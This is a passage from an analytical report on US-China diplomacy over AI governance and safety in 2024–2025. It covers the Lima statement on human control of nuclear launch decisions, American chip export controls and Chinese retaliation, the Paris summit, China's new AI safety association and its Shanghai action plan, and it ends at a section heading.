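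The critics are right about the July resolution, which is a development text with a few sentences on risk. Their case against the plan is weaker, and depends on what happened in the workshops. Teaching officials to test a model before using it in a hospital would be safety work, while a tour of Chinese products would be sales promotion. Wang's figures would include both. China later linked capacity-building to safety more explicitly. CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that in July 2026 China released an action plan on AI ethics, prepared under the guidance of its industry ministry, that treats risk management and help with governance as parts of the same task.

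## Late 2024: nuclear launch decisions and Biden's last chip rules

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden held his last meeting as president with Xi Jinping, during a summit of Pacific economies in Lima, Peru. They affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, in Seoul, China had declined to endorse a broader promise of the same kind. On 2 December the Biden administration issued its largest set of chip controls in more than a year.

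### The Western pledge and China's refusal in Seoul

A government's nuclear command system is the sensors, communications and people it uses to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send the order. AI could be used at any of these stages, and the main fear is that a software error would push leaders towards a launch before anyone noticed the error.

In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, France, the United Kingdom and the United States (2022) became the first nuclear powers to promise human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) repeated the promise and applied it to presidential decisions to start and to stop using the weapons. Neither version of the promise mentions AI, though American officials later cited it as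 a commitment about AI. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond a leader's choice to the warnings and analysis that reach the leader.

In November 2023, before the Woodside summit, press reports suggested that Xi and Biden would ban AI from the control of nuclear warheads. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reported that experts doubted this because neither government had shown any sign of accepting a binding limit on its use of AI. The two presidents announced no such ban at the summit.

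Washington then asked publicly on 2 May 2024, twelve days before the Geneva talks, when the State Department's Paul Dean said that the United States "would welcome a similar statement" from China and Russia, as The Japan Times (2024) reported. "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI," he added, according to Fox News' *State Department wants China, Russia to declare AI won't control nuclear weapons*.

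Liang and Kuramitsu (2024) reported in *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* that China had given no substantive answer to three American proposals from November 2023, on notice of missile launches, a crisis hotline and avoiding clashes in space. It had also declined a follow-up meeting, and in July 2024 it suspended the arms control talks. Beijing preferred to discuss a promise by nuclear states never to use the weapons first. The American official in charge of arms control told senators that she knew of a specific Chinese proposal on this, but that the administration had yet to consider it. Chinese officials may have seen little reason to endorse Washington's nuclear principle while their own proposal went unanswered.

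The next opportunity was a summit on military AI in Seoul on 9 and 10 September, the successor to the 2023 meeting in The Hague. The summit's nonbinding text, the "Blueprint for Action", called for human control of, and involvement in, nuclear decisions. It closely followed the Western wording of 2022, including the part about informing those decisions. About 60 countries endorsed it, but China, which attended the summit, did not. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), a report by the news agency AFP, said that the Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

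The nuclear clause is one likely reason, since China had endorsed the 2023 Hague text, which had no such clause. But the blueprint was also more detailed on military AI in general, and Beijing could have objected to that. The chip thresholds were the same at the time of the Seoul and Lima meetings, so they don't explain the different outcomes.

### What the unofficial talks contributed

American and Chinese experts had agreed on the principle before their presidents did. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and a security centre at Tsinghua University have run a track two dialogue on military AI since October 2019. Brookings's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published shortly before the Geneva talks, listed the group's shared understandings, including that humans must control, and be responsible for, "the final decision to use nuclear weapons".

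That wording is closer than the Western pledge to what the presidents said in Lima. Both the experts and the presidents mentioned only the decision itself, not the information used to make it. The similarity is some evidence that the presidents' language came from the track two talks, although two groups looking for the easiest point of agreement could have reached it separately.

Participants in the unofficial talks claim more influence for them. In the Brookings Institution's *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American side, presented the Lima statement as an endorsement of the group's principle. By then the group had met eleven times and published a glossary of AI terms. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who took part in the Thailand talks, went further in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss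 AI*, saying the agreement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" at the unofficial level.

What is said at such meetings could plausibly reach governments. Shanahan's group met Pentagon officials before flying to Thailand and planned to report back afterwards, according to DefenseScoop. Sarah Beran, who handled China at Biden's National Security Council, described a similar case for the KPBS report. After Beijing cut off military talks in 2022, American officials used track two meetings to suggest at what level and on what topics the talks might resume, then negotiated the details formally.

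These accounts come from Americans with an interest in showing that the meetings are useful. Qian Xiao of Tsinghua, who has attended the Brookings dialogue since the start, was more guarded. She thought it had built understanding among the experts, but said tension between the two countries had made progress difficult and "to some degree limited". China declined the Seoul text about four months after Brookings reported agreement among the experts, so their agreement was not enough to produce an official one.

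By November, the wording was also narrower, the setting was bilateral, and Donald Trump had won the US presidential election. China's account of the Lima meeting stresses a smooth transition between administrations, and Beijing may have wanted to leave Trump's team a modest success to build on. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) says only that agreement came "after months of reported resistance". In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter asked Sullivan why China had changed its position since Seoul. He would not speak for Beijing, but said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside."

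### The readouts from Lima

The two governments published separate accounts and did not sign a joint document. The Chinese Foreign Ministry published two accounts, a few hours apart, on 17 November.

| | US readout | First Chinese text | Second Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control over the decision to use them | The same | The same |
| AI risk and safety | Address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety | Not mentioned | Deal with the risks and make AI safer |
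| Military AI | Develop it prudently and responsibly | Not mentioned | Be prudent and responsible |
| Technology restrictions | The US will keep its advanced technology from being used against its security | "Small yard, high fences" is not what a major country should do | The same, under the label of US "suppression" |

The first Chinese text, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), includes only cooperation, "AI for good for all" and the sentence on nuclear launch decisions in its passage on AI. The second, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), follows the White House version almost clause by clause. Diplomats had probably agreed on the whole passage in advance, and the ministry then shortened it for its first text.

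The Chinese readout from Woodside a year earlier had not used "risk" or "safety" in any passage on AI. The second Lima text included both ideas, which brought Beijing's description of the dialogue closer to Washington's. Chinese readers were less likely to see this change, because the Chinese-language readout that Han and Yang filed for Xinhua includes the nuclear sentence but omits the wording on AI risk and military AI.

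Neither government's account mentions AI in the sentence on nuclear weapons, which is tied to AI only by its position in a passage on the subject. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) made the connection explicit by writing of human control "instead of AI".

Xi raised the chip controls at the same meeting. Sullivan told reporters that the objections were no surprise, that Biden had defended the policy again, and that the administration would continue it "until the end of this term". This means the Chinese delegation agreed to the nuclear statement after a clear signal that doing so would not loosen the chip controls.

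### What the statement leaves open

The presidents did not define "human control". Suppose an early-warning program reports incoming missiles with high confidence and ranks the possible responses, and a leader with ten minutes to decide approves the first one. This would satisfy the Lima statement because a human made the decision, even if the leader had no practical way to check the program. The Western formula is stricter because it also requires human involvement in producing the warning. Neither formula bans AI from a nuclear command system.

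The Lima statement has no provision for verification either. Satellite images can show missile silos but not the software an early-warning centre runs, and no nuclear power would readily let a rival inspect that software. The statement is also not legally binding, covers only two of the nuclear powers and sets no date for further talks.

Sullivan defended it as a first step. He worried that, in the longer term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, though he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI.

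MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the presidents did not make a formal agreement. On their account, each government already thought the restraint wise and did not make it conditional on the other's, so only the timing and context of the announcement were open to negotiation. They are right about the substance, since neither country gave anything up. But they probably understate the diplomacy, because the two governments' texts are too similar for the wording to be a coincidence, and China had taken more than six months to answer Washington's public request.

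On the day of the Lima statement, Sullivan admitted that he had no assurance that Trump's team would carry it forward. In April 2025, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* proposed an official dialogue on military AI, starting from the statement.

Even so, the Lima meeting is evidence that China's participation had not collapsed. Two years after the first chip rule and more than a year after the second, China accepted a specific sentence about nuclear weapons from the US, even though the US was restricting its access to chips. China was still refusing to discuss arms control with the US at the time.

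### A network of safety institutes without China

Four days after the Lima meeting, American officials opened the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain founded the first in 2023, and *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) describes it as the "blueprint" for the others. The network's purpose is to share research and develop common ways of testing models. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

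China was not a member of the network, but its absence is weak evidence of whether it was willing to take part. The network grew out of the leaders' session at the Seoul summit in May, to which the hosts had not invited China. China also had no single body that called itself a safety institute in November 2024, though the network's hosts could have found a Chinese counterpart if they had wanted one.

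MacCarthy and Schonander call the exclusion unfortunate. A month before the launch, Singer had argued for working with Beijing on the same subjects. He pointed out that Chinese leaders repeatedly praised Bletchley and that Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had called for measures to prevent a loss of human control over AI. He also gave the best reason for caution, that technical exchanges on safety could inadvertently improve China's AI. Governments could reduce that risk by limiting what they shared, for instance to emergency plans.

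The Commerce Department ran both the American safety institute and the chip controls. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, addressed the network's opening meeting on 20 November, and her department announced the new chip rules twelve days later.

### The rules of 2 December

BIS did not change its thresholds for processors in December, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20 in China. The new rules targeted what Chinese companies needed to make competing chips.

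The most important new restriction was on high-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers make it by stacking memory chips on top of one another and placing the stack beside a processor, which can then draw data from it very quickly. BIS introduced a measure for it:

memory bandwidth density = gigabytes per second ÷ area of the stack in square millimetres

Exporters needed a licence for any stack with a density above 2. HBM3, a common type at the time, moved about 819 gigabytes per second and covered roughly 120 square millimetres, which gives a density of nearly 7. BIS said every stack then in production was over the limit. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron made almost all of the world's supply, and BIS applied the rule to foreign-made stacks too.

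The restriction did not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, provided that the product's main function was processing. Nvidia could therefore ship an H20 with its memory attached, but Huawei could not buy the same memory separately for its own AI chips. Reports of planned limits on high-bandwidth memory had circulated since the summer, and several Chinese companies had stockpiled it.

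BIS also made two other changes:

- **Equipment.** It added 24 types of chipmaking machine and three types of software to the controls. It also extended its authority over machines made abroad with American technology, but exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that had adequate controls of their own.
- **Entity List.** It added 140 organisations, nearly all of them Chinese. They included makers of chipmaking equipment, such as Naura and Piotech, as well as chip factories and investment firms.

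In 2022 BIS had tried to keep advanced foreign machines out of Chinese factories. By listing equipment makers, it was now also trying to stop Chinese firms from developing replacements.

### The ban on gallium, germanium and antimony

China's Ministry of Commerce retaliated the next day by announcing that in principle it would no longer allow exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and certain superhard materials to the United States. It also banned the export of any dual-use goods to American military users and tightened checks on graphite. Antimony is used in ammunition and flame retardants, among other products.

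China's 2023 licence rules for gallium and germanium applied to buyers everywhere, but its December order targeted the United States. China also warned companies in other countries not to pass Chinese materials on to American buyers, claiming authority abroad much as Washington does with its rules on foreign-made goods. The order had less immediate effect than its wording suggests because, according to Chinese customs data, China had shipped no gallium or germanium metal directly to the United States in the first ten months of 2024.

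Four Chinese industry associations also advised their members to be wary of buying American chips, and on 9 December the market regulator opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia. China's response was much quicker and broader than in 2022, when it waited two months before filing a complaint at the World Trade Organization.

None of these measures concerned AI safety talks. It would be tempting to add the Lima statement to this and conclude that Beijing cooperated on AI risk while retaliating over chips, but the dates don't allow it:

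| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 September 2024 | China does not endorse the Seoul blueprint |
| 16 November | Xi and Biden make the nuclear statement in Lima |
| 20 November | The network of safety institutes meets without China |
| 2 December | BIS issues the new chip rules |
| 3 December | China bans mineral exports to the United States |
| 13–15 January 2025 | BIS issues its last rules under Biden |
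| 20 January | Trump takes office |

Xi agreed to the Lima statement under the October 2023 rules, so his agreement is not evidence of how China reacted to the December rules. At most, it suggests that Beijing expected more controls and went ahead anyway. After 2 December, the two governments had no AI meeting scheduled that China could have cancelled, and the Biden administration, with seven weeks left, was unlikely to arrange one. A group on capacity building did meet at the United Nations that month, but China had founded it, so the meeting is weak evidence of China's attitude to Washington.

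The sequence may have mattered more for what Chinese officials learned from it. Beijing had given Biden a statement he wanted, and his administration tightened the controls sixteen days later. Washington had never offered restraint in return, so it broke no promise. But a Chinese official who favoured cooperation on AI safety could not have claimed that cooperating made the United States more flexible on chips.

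### The last rules, in January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which extended licence requirements for advanced AI chips to the whole world. The United States and 18 close allies could buy the chips nearly without limit, and most other countries received a quota. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred from buying them.

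Each country in the middle group had a standard quota of 790 million points of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027. Nvidia's H100, then the usual chip for training large models, scores about 15,800, so the quota allowed roughly 50,000 H100s. Small orders did not count towards the quota, and trusted companies could apply for more.

The framework also extended export controls to AI models for the first time. Developers needed a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, except to allies. Models whose weights anyone could download were exempt.

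China already could not legally buy the best American chips, so the framework affected it mainly by narrowing the routes through third countries. The framework also helped China's diplomacy, because many of the governments that Beijing was courting with capacity building were now subject to an American limit on computing power. The July resolution's clause on a "non-discriminatory business environment" described their complaint as well as China's. China's Ministry of Commerce condemned the framework as an abuse of export controls. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply.

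Two days later, BIS addressed a different weakness. In October 2024, analysts had found a processor made by TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, inside an AI product from Huawei, which was on the Entity List. The design had apparently reached TSMC through another company. BIS therefore told factories to presume that any advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless BIS trusted the designer, or a trusted firm packaged the chip and confirmed that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

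On the same day, BIS added Zhipu AI and several of its subsidiaries to the Entity List, saying their research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. Eight months earlier, it had been the only Chinese company among the sixteen that made safety commitments at the Seoul summit.

Those commitments never offered protection from export controls, and a developer that tests its models carefully can still work for the army. But the listing made it harder for American companies to deal with the only Chinese developer that had made the same commitments they had. It also gave other Chinese companies less reason to think signing would improve their standing in Washington.

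## February to July 2025: Paris, the H20 ban and the Shanghai plan

Less than a month after BIS put Zhipu AI on the Entity List, China signed the joint statement of the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the summits at Bletchley and Seoul. The United States and Britain did not sign. By the end of July, Washington had blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China and then promised to allow them again, and Beijing had published a thirteen-point plan for governing AI and proposed a new international organisation.

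| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10–11 February | Paris summit; Chinese experts launch a counterpart to foreign safety institutes |
| 25 March | BIS adds one of the new body's members to the Entity List |
| 9 April | Washington tells Nvidia that the H20 needs a licence |
| 13 May | BIS drops the diffusion framework and warns about Huawei's Ascend chips |
| 14 July | Nvidia announces that Washington will license the H20 |
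| 23 July | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan |
| 26 July | China publishes its Global AI Governance Action Plan |

### The Paris statement

China sent a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, to the Paris summit as Xi Jinping's special representative. He far outranked the vice minister who had gone to Bletchley, but a junior delegate would have stood out in Paris, because France had invited heads of government and the American vice president, JD Vance, attended. The United States had issued three sets of chip rules in the ten weeks before the summit, but Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China.

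According to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), 58 countries signed, including France and its co-organiser, India. The European Union and the African Union Commission also signed.

The Paris statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) says little about safety. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "noted" the voluntary commitments companies had made there. They called for a global reflection on many subjects, including safety, gender equality and intellectual property. The only specific danger they promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity", for example from disinformation. Ministers at Seoul had wanted proposals on thresholds for severe risks to be ready for the summit in France, but the statement doesn't mention thresholds, catastrophic harm or loss of control. Krishnamurthy (2025) reported in *AI Action Summit* that the summit sidelined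 discussion of AI risks.

Much of the rest suited Beijing. The signatories supported capacity building for developing countries, cited the General Assembly's resolutions on AI and backed the UN's planned scientific panel and global dialogue on AI governance. They also listed China's World AI Conference among the coming "milestones".

China's signature in Paris is therefore weaker evidence of interest in safety than its signature at Bletchley, where it accepted language on catastrophic harm. Refusing to sign did not necessarily mean a lack of interest, either. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately address national security. Vance, by contrast, told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

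### A Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

On the second day of the summit, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at a side event. The official list of side events labelled it the Chinese equivalent of an AI safety institute, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) reported. It has eight members, all of which existed before:

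- **Universities.** Tsinghua University, which supplies the association's address and telephone number, and Peking University.
- **Research centres.** The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- **Institutes under the industry ministry.** The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which evaluates AI models, and the China Center for Information Industry Development.

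The last of these surprised Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), whose *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* is the most detailed study of the association. The centre has little connection to AI safety. It coordinates more than twenty industry bodies, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, which had warned its members against American chips two months earlier. The study suggests that the centre may have joined to provide administrative support or represent developers' interests.

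The association mainly represents China in talks with foreign institutes. It does not test models itself, but several of its members do, for example by checking whether a model will advise users on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, whereas the British institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Geopolitechs described the association as a loose network without a secretariat or executive body, and said this might mean the Chinese government had not decided how to approach AI safety.

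Its relationship with the government is also unclear. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who became its public champion, said it had government support, but no ministry is publicly in charge of it. Its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", while its English name reverses the two.

The document that the association presented in Paris went much further on risk than the summit's own statement. It contained six proposals:

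- a global framework with the UN as the central forum and an active role for national safety institutes;
- joint work against misuse, including by terrorists and organised criminals;
- scientific agreement on red lines, with early warning thresholds for systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans";
- sharing of information on safety standards, regulation and research;
- international research networks and expert panels to identify and assess risks;
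- help for developing countries with governing AI, including platforms for safety testing.

China had not signed the Seoul ministers' statement on such thresholds, but Chinese experts with close official ties were now proposing them, though the document did not commit the Chinese government. At the same summit, two more Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, adopted the company commitments that Zhipu had made in Seoul.

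BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to the Entity List six weeks after the launch, linking it to AI models and advanced chips for military use. The listing restricts exports to the academy but does not forbid Americans to talk to it. Singer and colleagues still expected the listing to hinder contact with the association's members. Other governments had more freedom, and Singapore had already worked with the academy on red-teaming, in which testers look for an AI system's weaknesses by trying to make it misbehave.

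### The H20 ban and its reversal

On 9 April, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Washington imposed the requirement by notifying the company directly, without changing the published thresholds, and now also took account of the H20's fast memory and links. Fortune (2025) reported that the requirement also covered AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips.

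US officials were concerned that Chinese buyers would use H20s in supercomputers. A research group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* argued that this was already happening. It said Tencent, a Chinese internet company, had installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, "very likely" in breach of existing limits on chips for supercomputers. It made a similar claim about the machine used by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose R1 model had startled investors in January. Both claims were the group's own inferences rather than BIS findings.

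Nvidia at first expected to lose $5.5 billion on stock and purchase commitments. The figures that NVIDIA (2025) published in May put that loss slightly lower, but included large losses of sales:

| Effect of the H20 requirement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Charge for excess stock and purchase commitments | $4.5 billion |
| H20 sales it could not ship in the quarter to 27 April | $2.5 billion |
| Expected loss of H20 sales in the following quarter | About $8.0 billion |

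Before the requirement, Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the same quarter, about a tenth of its revenue. Chinese customers were still buying many chips under the 2023 rule, and the April requirement affected them much more than the 2024 revisions had.

On 13 May, BIS announced that it was dropping the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, two days before companies had to start complying. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the bureau cited complaints that the worldwide licensing system was holding back innovation and harming relations with countries in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe. BIS promised a replacement, and the earlier restrictions on sales to China remained in force.

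BIS issued three pieces of guidance on the same day. They covered the use of chips to train AI models, the diversion of chips to unauthorised buyers, and advanced chips from China, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). The last was the most unusual because it was aimed at users of Chinese products. BIS named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D processors.

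BIS presumed that Huawei's chips fell under the foreign direct product rule and that somebody had broken American rules in designing or making them. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service an item if they know that such a violation has occurred. A company running Huawei's Ascend chips in a Malaysian data centre could therefore break American law even if it had no dealings with Americans.

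BIS first announced that using Huawei's chips anywhere in the world violated its controls. Within days it softened the press release to a warning about risk but left the guidance in place. China's Ministry of Commerce threatened legal action against anyone who helped carry out the guidance. The warning also put at risk China's offers of AI infrastructure to developing countries, because a customer who accepted Huawei's chips in place of Nvidia's now risked American penalties.

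On 14 July, Nvidia announced that the US government had assured it of licences for the H20. The licence requirement remained, but officials said they would treat applications differently. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, connected the decision to a trade deal under which China would supply rare-earth magnets. He also argued that selling China a less capable chip would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Washington was willing to trade access to chips for Chinese concessions, but Lutnick did not mention any promise on AI safety.

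The announcement had no immediate effect on shipments. Nvidia reported no H20 sales to customers in China in the quarter that ended on 27 July, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company's sales to customers with billing addresses in China had fallen to $2.8 billion, from $3.7 billion a year earlier. When Chinese officials presented their plan for AI in Shanghai on 26 July, the US had promised to reverse the ban but had not yet done so.

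### The thirteen points of the Shanghai plan

Premier Li Qiang announced the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference. An opinion article in the Chinese state press, Liu (2025), in *A new paradigm*, says China and "global partners" initiated it together, but the plan has no list of signatories. It calls on governments, companies and researchers to act, without binding any of them. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) sets out thirteen points:

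| Point | Subject | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opportunities | Wide participation in developing and adopting AI |
| 2 | Innovation | International research platforms and fewer technology barriers |
| 3 | Industry | AI in manufacturing, health care, education, farming and other fields |
| 4 | Infrastructure | Clean power, data centres and computing power, with help for developing countries |
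| 5 | Open ecosystem | Open-source communities with technical safety guidelines |
| 6 | Data | High-quality shared data, privacy and less bias |
| 7 | Energy and environment | Efficiency standards and low-power chips |
| 8 | Standards | Work through international standards bodies, including on security and ethics |
| 9 | Public sector | AI in public services, with regular safety assessments |
| 10 | Safety | Risk assessment, testing, tiered controls and emergency response |
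| 11 | United Nations | Carry out the Global Digital Compact and start two UN bodies on AI |
| 12 | Capacity building | Shared infrastructure, laboratories, training and recognition of safety assessments |
| 13 | Participation | Exchanges among companies, researchers and officials |

The Global Digital Compact is a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024. The two UN bodies are the scientific panel and the global dialogue that the Paris statement had also supported.

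Most of the plan's safety content is in point 10. It calls for a system to test and evaluate AI risks, and for "categorized and tiered management", meaning different controls for different types of system and levels of danger. It also calls on governments and developers to share information about threats and prepare emergency responses. The plan recommends ways to trace AI services to prevent abuse, and research to make AI more interpretable, so that people can understand how a system reaches its results.

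China's leaders had already endorsed some of these practical measures at home. The Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, held a study session on AI in April, after the H20 notice. Singer and colleagues report that it warned of "unprecedented risks" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. The overlap suggests that point 10 was not written only for foreign audiences.

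Point 12 also proposes platforms on which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments. A developer could then test a model once instead of in every market. That would help Chinese companies sell AI abroad, but other governments would first have to trust the Chinese testers, and the plan doesn't explain how to establish that trust.

The plan also does not mention catastrophic harm, loss of human control or military AI, though Xi had called for human control and prudence in military use in his 2023 initiative. It sets no thresholds of the kind that the association had proposed in Paris. Officials could apply point 10 equally to a chatbot that leaks personal data and to one that helps to build a weapon.

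The plan covers computing less than one might expect from a government under chip controls. Point 4 calls for faster construction of data centres and "intelligent computing power", and for common standards for computing power. Such standards could make it easier for customers to use Chinese processors alongside Nvidia's, although the plan does not give this as a reason. Point 12 encourages leading AI countries to build infrastructure with poorer ones. The plan mentions chips by name only in point 7, which recommends low-power chips to save energy.

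The plan comes closest to a protest in point 2, which calls for efforts to "reduce and remove technology barriers". This is milder than the 2023 initiative, which opposed "unilateral coercive measures". Point 5 supports the open flow only of "non-sensitive" technology, so every government, including the American one, can decide what is sensitive. Beijing apparently wanted a text that other countries could adopt without taking its side against Washington. Li raised the shortage of chips in his speech instead.

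Singer and colleagues had written in June that the conference would be an early test of whether the association's launch would lead to concrete commitments on frontier safety. The results were mixed. The association reissued the safety pledge that seventeen Chinese companies had signed in December 2024, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that DeepSeek, which had signed the original, was missing the second time. None of the Chinese companies that had joined the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance was patchy in other countries too. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory went further, publishing a plan for managing frontier risks and the results of tests on models with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

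Other announcements had little to do with such risks. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) lists MAZU, an early-warning system for natural disasters, and an initiative on open-source AI.

### The proposed World AI Cooperation Organization

Li also announced that China had proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation (Cheng, 2025, *China releases AI action plan days after the U.S*). Officials named it the World AI Cooperation Organization and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. They presented it as a way to help developing countries benefit from AI and to coordinate countries' rules and technical standards.

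The proposal left open most of the questions that would determine the organisation's importance, such as who would pay for it, how members would vote and whether it could inspect anything. It also did not give safety a separate place. The organisation could still have some influence on how countries test AI systems if Beijing wanted it to coordinate standards.

Xi's 2023 initiative had asked governments to discuss a new AI institution within the UN framework. China was now offering to host one, while the action plan released on the same day called the UN the "main channel" for digital governance. Beijing did not see a contradiction, but a headquarters in Shanghai would give it more control over staff and agendas than it had at the UN in New York.

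### Washington's plan, three days earlier

The White House had published its own plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July. It is a set of instructions to US government departments rather than an appeal to the world like the Chinese plan.

| | US plan | Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | American leadership in AI | International cooperation and development |
| Safety | Test advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons; fund research on interpretability and control | Test and classify systems by risk; share information on threats; fund research on interpretability |
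| Computing | Enforce chip controls more strictly; export American systems to allies | Build more computing capacity; help developing countries use it |
| International bodies | Counter Chinese influence in them | Use the UN as the main channel |

China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) treats the American plan as part of a shift from governing shared risks to competing over technology. That is a fair description of the plan's foreign policy, but it fits the plan's approach to safety less well. The American plan is more specific than the Chinese one about the most dangerous uses of advanced models, though it does not suggest working with China to address them.

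Several accounts emphasise that China's plan came days after the American one. *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), by the US standards organisation ANSI, also describes the plan as building on Xi's 2023 initiative, which better explains its origins. Trump had ordered the American plan in January with a 180-day deadline of 22 July, and China had also held its conference in July the year before. Beijing could have sharpened Li's speech after seeing the American plan, but it could hardly have drafted a thirteen-point plan in three days.

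### Did China fill a gap, or build its own institutions because it was shut out?

By July 2025 the United States had stepped back from international work on AI safety. It had rejected the Paris statement and renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though the centre kept many of its functions. Much of the $11 million that Washington had promised to the network of safety institutes was also in doubt, including $3.8 million that was to come through the foreign aid agency the Trump administration was dismantling. Singer and colleagues saw a possible "leadership vacuum" that China could partly fill.

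That may describe the effect of the American withdrawal better than China's reasons for acting. In June 2024, Chinese experts publicly discussed founding a safety institute. That September, before Trump's re-election, Zeng Yi, a member of a national committee on AI governance, showed a slide at the UN with almost the same name that the association later used in Chinese. The action plan and the cooperation organisation also developed ideas from 2023, when Washington was still promoting safety talks. The American retreat gave these projects a more receptive audience, and perhaps encouraged Beijing to announce the organisation in the summer of 2025.

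The argument that China acted because others had shut it out is stronger for the association. China was absent from the network of safety institutes in November 2024, although individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings. DigiChina gives three possible explanations: Chinese bureaucracy moved too slowly, the organisers wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials feared founding an institute and then not being invited. Only the second is exclusion in the strict sense. But in all three cases, the lack of a recognised Chinese counterpart made it harder for China to take part, and the association provided one.

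The association's founders, however, were asking to join the foreign institutes rather than compete with them. They copied the institutes' label, launched the association at a summit hosted by a Western government and gave the institutes a role in their proposals. The cooperation organisation is better described as a rival, since China would host it and could shape its rules from the start. Exclusion is still only part of the reason for proposing it, because China had a seat at the UN and had just signed in Paris, so it did not need a new body to be heard.

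Chip controls may have made the organisation more attractive to Beijing, because developing countries had their own complaints about access to computing power. But the controls do not explain its timing well. In the sixteen weeks before the Shanghai conference, Washington tightened the controls on the H20 and then promised to relax them, while China went ahead with its preparations.

In March China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, warned that AI could open "Pandora's box" and called for the two countries to cooperate on governing it. The relaxation in July was probably a weak test of whether easier access to chips would bring Beijing back to direct talks on AI risk, because Washington had attached no request for talks to the H20 licences and the Shanghai plan came only twelve days after Nvidia's announcement.

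## August to December 2025: chips as part of trade talks

Between August and December 2025, the United States twice agreed to allow sales of restricted chips to China in exchange for a share of the revenue. It also suspended another export rule in return for Chinese concessions on minerals. China continued its AI diplomacy at the United Nations and in Asia. The two governments negotiated often, but there is no record of formal talks on AI risk.

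| Date in 2025 | Chips and minerals | China's AI diplomacy and policy |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | Trump confirms a 15 percent share of H20 revenue | |
| 26 August | | The UN creates a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI |
| 15 September | China's market regulator finds against Nvidia | Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework |
| 24 September | | Statement at the UN Security Council |
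| 29 September | BIS extends Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries | |
| 9 October | China widens its rare earth controls | |
| 30 October | Trump and Xi agree a truce in Busan | Xi names AI as an area for cooperation |
| 1 November | | Xi promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization |
| 8 December | Trump says he will allow H200 sales | |

### A price for the H20

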